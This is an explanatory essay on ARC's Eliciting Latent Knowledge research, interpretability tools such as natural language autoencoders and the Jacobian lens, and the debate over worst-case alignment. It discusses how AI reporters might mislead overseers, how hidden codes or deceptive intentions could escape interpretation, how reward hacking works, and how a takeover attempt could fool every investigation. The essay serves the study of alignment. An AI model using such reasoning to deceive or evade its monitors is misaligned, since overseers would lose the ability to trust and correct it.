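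Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and a score of 0 means doing no better than always guessing the mean activation. The autoencoders for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

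ARC had warned that a reporter could hide information in its choice of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so there was little sign of a hidden code.

The researchers also checked whether the descriptions corresponded to anything the model used. When Claude Opus 4.6 was partway through a couplet, the description suggested it was going to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's real activation. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

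Many statements in the descriptions are nevertheless false. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, statements about the text from the Opus 4.6 autoencoder were plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for people and other named things, and 24% for details. The same study tested whether good reconstruction requires true descriptions. Training normally starts from another model's guesses about what an activation might contain. The researchers trained one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B from ordinary guesses and another from deliberately false ones:

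| Initial guesses | Variance explained after training | Plausible statements before reinforcement learning | Plausible statements afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The second autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as well as the first, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false guesses usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the part of each guess about the last word scored 0.67. False statements might also vary with the activations in regular ways that the second model learns to decode.

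Training for reconstruction did remove statements that carried no information. When every initial guess ended with a call for the destruction of Carthage, the phrase disappeared within 100 training steps. But a false statement can survive if it helps to identify the activation, which is the same problem as with made-up dictionaries. False statements may be less of a problem in larger models. The Opus 4.6 descriptions were much more plausible than those for Qwen, despite a lower reconstruction score of 0.61.

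Checking descriptions against the text does not show whether they are right about the model's own beliefs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined one such belief, that the model is being tested. The descriptions mentioned this more often during tests than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the tests more realistic. The mentions varied as expected even when the model voiced almost no suspicion, which is reasonable evidence that the descriptions can pick up a broad theme. A question about a particular diamond is closer to the details that the descriptions often get wrong.

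### Concepts outside the readable part

A simpler method gets words from activations without training another language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change in an activation would affect the words a model goes on to produce. For each layer ℓ, the lens is a matrix

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

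where h_ℓ is an activation at that layer and h_final is the final layer's activation at the same word or a later one. The researchers average over a thousand prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and applying the model's usual last step gives a ranked list of words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, these lists included concepts that the model had not stated, such as a bug in some code or a malicious instruction in search results. The matrix is large, but a short program can compute it from the model and the prompts, without any labels. So for concepts that the lens can read, a translator exists and has a short description once the model is given.

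The lens works only with single tokens, and its output is mostly unreadable in the first third of the layers. Most of the model's representational features also lie outside the part the lens reads. When the researchers suppressed the readable part, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, but it struggled with more complex reasoning. The unread part therefore supports much of what the model can do, and nobody knows how much of it people could understand.

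The lens also finds concepts through the words a model might output, and language models learn their words from people, so it could miss a concept that has no human name, even if the model relied on it. If a thief fooled the camera by a method nobody had thought of, the lens might produce "fake" or "theft", which would be enough for the owner. But it could do so only if the predictor had connected the method to those words, and a system trained on video alone might have no words to connect it to.

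## Whether to design for the worst case

The predictors in ARC's counterexamples only have to be possible. A training method loses the builder-breaker game if it fails on a predictor with huge, irregular concepts, even if no real network ever has such concepts. Current networks look much more readable than such a predictor, so it is fair to ask why failing on a merely possible predictor should count against a method.

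### Why ARC chose the standard

Christiano and colleagues mainly worried that a method relying on people to see through an AI system's tricks might work until systems surpass people in some important area, then fail soon afterwards. Researchers may have little chance to study the failure before then, because less capable systems wouldn't produce it. If progress is fast, developers would have little time to invent another method.

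In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, meaning that developers could no longer get competitive work out of a system without it taking over. He also doubts that seeing the methods fail would show anyone how to replace them, because a takeover might just be today's cheating carried out by a smarter model.

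ARC also has practical reasons for designing for the worst case. Christiano and colleagues can test many training strategies on paper in the time it would take to run an experiment on one. The test cases they use are much tidier than real networks, but they think it would be odd for a reporter to work on a messy predictor and fail on a plain Bayes net.

They also suggest that a worst-case method may be easier to find than one that merely works in practice. Researchers can drop an idea at the first counterexample, without waiting for experiments or arguing over mixed results, which greatly narrows the search. But this helps only if a worst-case method exists.

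Christiano and colleagues describe two reasons for optimism about AI alignment. Some people expect ELK to be easy in practice because reporters trained on simple questions will keep answering honestly. Others expect trouble only from very powerful systems, and hope that weaker ones, doing work people can check piece by piece, will solve the problem first. Worst-case research could help either way by identifying which failures to test for and how far to trust the weaker systems.

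### ARC's own odds

ARC did not expect the worst case to be typical. Christiano and colleagues doubted that deep physical mismatches would occur. They were also unsure how much of ELK's remaining difficulty lies in ontology identification, the problem of matching an AI system's concepts to human ones. They thought it might be 50% or only 5%. Most of the rest would come from predictors that contain learned optimisers, parts that pursue goals of their own.

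Christiano, one of the main advocates of designing for the worst case, gave perhaps a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible, and a 25% chance of progress within a year that would qualitatively change the picture. These are his personal judgments, and his co-authors had different views.

### Unlucky predictors and well-chosen plans

A reporter can face a worst case in two ways. Training might happen to produce a predictor whose concepts are unusually hard to translate, or the SmartVault might choose a plan that the reporter is wrong about.

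The argument for preparing for bad plans is much stronger, because the SmartVault searches for plans that look good. Suppose the reporter wrongly answers "safe" for one plan in a million, and the SmartVault searches through a billion plans. About 1,000 of them will get a false "safe". If one of these has a forecast video that looks better than the video for any honest plan, the system will carry it out and could lose the diamond.

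Nothing searches for untranslatable predictors in the same way. Gradient descent lowers the loss, and alien concepts would be a side effect. This is less reassuring if the model has goals of its own. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center points out that training has heavily optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nobody has optimised nature's parameters this way. The researcher is therefore willing to learn about the world's data from samples, but wants to examine the model's internals.

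### Problems that are hard only in theory

Many computing problems are usually easy but very hard in the worst case. The simplex method, for example, finds the best solution that satisfies a set of linear constraints by moving from corner to corner of a many-sided shape. In 1972, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems with n variables on which a standard version of the method visits all 2ⁿ corners, or about 10¹⁵ corners for 50 variables. The method usually finishes quickly on problems that arise in practice, and people used it for decades before anyone had a good explanation of why.

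One critic compared ontology identification to Rice's theorem, which implies that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way. Programmers still check a great deal of software, and the critic doubted that thinking about the theorem helps them.

A defender of the research replied that there was plenty of evidence that networks generalise well despite discouraging theorems, because the world is orderly, but no comparable evidence that translation would work without special effort. The more recent experiments on neurons and activations provide some evidence of this, mostly for concepts that people already have words for.

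The same caution applies to ARC's statement that the translator's complexity has no obvious upper limit. Failing to find a limit is evidence that the complexity keeps growing only to the extent that people have searched hard for one. The rules let the breaker win without such evidence. That is sensible for deciding whether to rely entirely on a method, since whoever deploys a dangerous system should have to show that it is safe, but it is a poor way to forecast what training will produce.

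### Failing a test that nothing can pass

If no method can meet the worst-case standard, the standard cannot distinguish good methods from bad ones. Suppose one method produces a human simulator for 1% of the predictors that developers might end up with, and another does so for 60%. The standard rejects both, although any developer would prefer the first.

A participant in ARC's contest made a similar complaint. They wanted ARC to rank proposals by how much each would reduce the chance of misalignment, and to discuss cases of medium difficulty. They also asked what ARC would do if it believed human-level AI was two years away and still had no worst-case solution.

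Nobody knows the percentages required for such a ranking. They depend on which predictors future training will produce, and there is no agreed way to assign probabilities to those. A counterexample can be useful without the percentages because it describes a specific failure that experimenters can look for. ARC's contest also gave prizes for partial success.

The objection is still a good one when developers have to choose between imperfect methods. Abram Demski's worry that the hardest versions of ELK are intractable supports it. If a test includes cases that no method could handle, developers can't learn much from a failure until someone separates those cases from the ones that matter.

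### Gao's two ways out

Leo Gao has asked how ELK might be solved in practice if it is impossible in general, and suggests two ways.

The first is that natural abstractions keep the translator short. If real predictors use concepts fairly close to ours, ARC's worst case doesn't arise. Language models are the most promising candidates, because human concepts are built into the text they learn from. Gao was once more optimistic about this, but came to suspect that these models' internal reasoning is quite alien even though their output is in language.

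Gao also argues that natural abstractions cannot remain optimal as predictors keep improving. With unlimited resources, the best way to predict a room is to simulate every molecule in it, so sufficiently good predictors must stop using human-like concepts. Concepts may be natural within some range of capability, but this helps only if the range includes dangerous systems. Evidence that concepts become more natural as models grow would not settle whether it does, since the trend could reverse later.

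Any predictor that could be built soon would be far from the molecule-by-molecule limit. The air in an ordinary room contains roughly 10²⁷ molecules, so a predictor with 10¹³ variables, the size in one of ARC's examples, would have one variable for every hundred trillion molecules. It would have to use summaries of some kind, though those summaries could still be strange.

Second, ARC's counterexample to AI-assisted labelling assumes that gradient descent can learn things that people and their assistants could not learn with a similar amount of computation. This assumption may be false. If science has no hard limit and needs only a little more computation than gradient descent, people could keep up with the predictor and label its hardest cases correctly.

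Gao notes that this would remove most of the reason for solving ELK. A reporter would only save people the work of finding answers they could reach anyway, much as a reward model saves developers from asking a person to rate every output. Gao was not very optimistic about existing proposals for scaling science, but held this view tentatively.

Human attention may be a tighter limit than computation. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano expects AI to speed up research, but thinks people may struggle to understand AI systems' solutions in unfamiliar fields quickly enough to trust and use them. A SmartVault owner with excellent scientific assistants would still have to understand their discoveries before labelling anything.

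### How alien Yudkowsky and Wentworth expect AI to be

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, expects a much worse mismatch than most. In a 2022 list of reasons to expect catastrophe, he wrote that AI does not use the concepts we use and is "utterly alien on a staggering scale".

Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, tries to find the single belief that explains most of their disagreement about AI. Wentworth's best guess is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. If it fails badly, Wentworth thinks that a 99% chance of doom is reasonable, for roughly these reasons:

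1. People will build goal-directed AI systems far more powerful than themselves.
2. A faithful translation of human concepts into such a system's terms will be extremely long, or won't fit in the system at all.
3. The system therefore cannot reliably follow instructions as people mean them. If it cares about "humans", it cares about its own version of the concept, and might replace us with something that fits it better.
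4. Interpretability can find only loose correlations, which fail when conditions change.
5. Once the system pursues its goals hard enough, the gap between its concepts and ours becomes fatal.

Wentworth calls the extreme form of the second step, in which no translation fits, a simplification. The more realistic worry is that the translation is long, so instilling it takes very high precision. This is similar to ARC's claim about length, but it concerns giving a system goals instead of asking it questions. If natural abstraction mostly holds, most human concepts have reasonably short translations and the usual technical approaches become possible again. Wentworth gives Yudkowsky's view a probability of about 10–20%.

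Yudkowsky's reply was more moderate than his list. He expects some agreement between an AI system's concepts and ours about the purely predictive side of nature, and would not be surprised if the system had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expects less agreement about actions and what one can do with things, and least about concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand". A system that never experiences effort might have no such concept, or it might sort things by how well each of seven different methods works on them. He also puts human values and corrigibility (a system's willingness to let people correct it) in this group.

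He also guessed that more of the disagreement was about whether machine learning can point a system at any intended goal, even when a fairly short translation exists. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed about this, because he doesn't expect ordinary training to do that either.

On Yudkowsky's graded view, a question about where the diamond is should be among the easier ones to translate, which favours ARC's decision to rely on narrow questions. Questions about whether the owner still controls the vault, or would approve of a plan, could be much harder. The worst-case standard does not account for these differences in difficulty, or for the difference between a 1% and a 20% chance of alien concepts. For someone deciding what to work on, Wentworth's estimate of 10–20% is high enough to justify some preparation.

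### Whether experiments would give warning

In December 2022, Christiano debated the difficulty of alignment with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Alfour expected AI systems to start representing information in new ways as they interacted with the world, for example by storing it outside their own networks. He thought interpretability tools that had worked in the laboratory would then stop working, when it was too late to study the change.

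Christiano replied that networks change how they represent things all the time, so researchers can study such changes in weaker systems. If the decisive change happens only once, he argued, Alfour needs to explain why it would coincide with the system becoming dangerous. Christiano was fairly confident that researchers could study reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how developers score it, well before it became catastrophic. If deceptive alignment turned out to be a problem, he thought there was a better than 50% chance that they could study it in advance too.

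They also discussed a planning system and a second system that supervises it. Alfour imagined that the supervisor can judge day-long plans, and that the planner then learns to plan years ahead. Christiano asked what would improve the planner without improving the supervisor, since both could be parts of one network and learn from the same data. He argued that training could always make the supervisor report what the planner implicitly believes, and would make it do something else only if the alternative gave a lower loss.

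This answers Alfour's question about capability, but not the one ELK raises about honesty. A human simulator can have the same loss as an honest supervisor, so training might produce the simulator even if its loss is no lower. Christiano said in the same debate that his research focused on cases where the planner understands something but the supervisor doesn't use that understanding in its answers.

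His position in the debate weakens the argument from timing, since many failures might give plenty of warning. He recommended looking for methods with no particular reason to break just when systems become dangerous, which is much easier than finding methods that survive every possible predictor. But a reporter that is wrong only where nobody can check it would not give such warning, unless researchers built test cases where they knew the answer and the reporter did not detect this.

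### From translation to explanation

From late 2022, ARC worked on mechanistic anomaly detection, its proposal for flagging videos in which the diamond appears safe for an unusual reason. To define what counts as a reason, ARC began to study heuristic explanations, arguments that use a network's structure to estimate its behavior without proving the estimate correct.

Explanations could also help to estimate the chance of very rare behaviour. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Jacob Hilton of ARC considers a developer who can run a model a billion times and wants to know about events rarer than one in a billion. If a catastrophic action has a one in ten billion chance per run, the developer has about a 10% chance of seeing it in those runs. Hilton is interested in such tiny probabilities because they can rise a lot when conditions change, and he describes this as a concern with worst-case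 behaviour.

Hilton's 2024 overview for the Alignment Research Center, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, set out how these projects were meant to fit together. In a comment on it, the interpretability researcher Dmitry Vaintrob said he liked the ideas but wanted a less ambitious version that would improve and test the assumptions people make when they analyse models, without treating ARC's approach as the foundation for a universal theory. Hilton called this probably the best critique of the agenda he had read since the work on heuristic explanations began.

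A more specific difficulty, raised in a discussion under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, is that an explanation has limited room and ordinary learning fills it with whatever improves performance. A model's hidden intention to deceive may do nothing to improve performance in training, yet a useful explanation has to include it while leaving out countless details that don't matter. The diamond that hardly ever cracks posed a similar problem, since tracking it hardly improves predictions.

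In September 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still described its work as formalising explanations to identify inputs that may lead to anomalous behaviour, but its immediate aim became more concrete that year. ARC wanted to estimate what a network will do at least as well as random sampling can, by analysing the network instead of running it on examples.

An Alignment Research Center researcher illustrates the difference with whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion. Score a number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and call the score λ(i). The task is to estimate the average score from m examples:

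Sampling: (1/m) × sum of λ(i) over the examples

Mechanistic estimate: (1/2³⁰) × sum of λ(i) over the examples

The first formula assumes that the unseen numbers resemble the seen ones. The second assumes that the scores behave like independent coin flips, so the scores of the unseen numbers should roughly cancel out. With 1,000 examples, sampling typically errs by about 0.03. The mechanistic estimate errs by only about 0.00003 if the coin-flip assumption is right. If 60% of the numbers scored +1, the true average would be 0.2, but the mechanistic estimate would stay close to zero.

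ARC hopes that whenever such an assumption fails, it fails for a structural reason that someone can find and add to the estimate. For the SmartVault, the estimate would have to include whatever structure in the network makes a hidden theft more likely than it first appears. This approach is appealing because the owner would not need to have seen an example of such a theft.

### Whether ARC still holds to the standard

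In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center still said it was unsatisfied with any algorithm if there was a plausible story of how it would eventually fail. It acknowledged that this approach may completely miss strategies that exploit structure in realistic models. Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*, part of an outside survey of AI safety research, also lists the agenda as aimed at the worst case.

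The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) technical work has become less strict in one respect. According to its matching sampling principle, every network architecture has some mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over networks with random parameters. Trained networks are far from random. An ARC researcher describes trying to close this gap by finding enough structure in a trained network that it looks like a typical member of some narrower family. This would turn a worst-case problem into an average-case one, but the researcher calls many of the ideas half-baked and says ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example.

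Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. Analysing a finished network scrambled this way would be hopeless, so ARC plans to watch training and record each piece of structure as it forms. This gives the builder information that the original game did not emphasise, since ARC's early proposals mostly started with a trained predictor.

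Christiano, who is back at ARC as executive director, calls its approach the most promising single backup plan in case more conventional methods fail. In *Returning to ARC* he describes two bets. He thinks the first, that everything a network does has a good explanation, is very likely to be right. He gives less than even odds to the second, that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete at about 10%. His earlier estimate of 50% was for a different question, whether a worst-case solution to ELK is possible at all.

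He still tests proposals against a model that is trying to get a low loss while planning to misbehave later. But much of the new plan avoids translation. Developers would estimate the chance that something would look horribly wrong if they investigated, instead of asking whether a model is "trying" to take over. They would expect this estimate to jump when a takeover attempt began.

That question is about what investigators would observe, so it doesn't require a map from the model's concepts to human ones. But it has the same weakness as the SmartVault's camera, because a takeover that fooled every investigation would not raise the estimate. Christiano acknowledges this and suggests asking what a large investigation would find if people first shut down all the AI systems. He thinks reliable answers to such questions would give developers most of what they need.

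For the remaining cases, people would have to refer to hidden facts directly. Christiano proposes defining the presence of the diamond as whatever causes certain regularities in what people observe. He gives some reasons why this should work, but says it is "far from a complete story". Work on mechanistic anomaly detection, which was meant to tell such causes apart, is mostly on hold while ARC tries to explain why models get a low loss.
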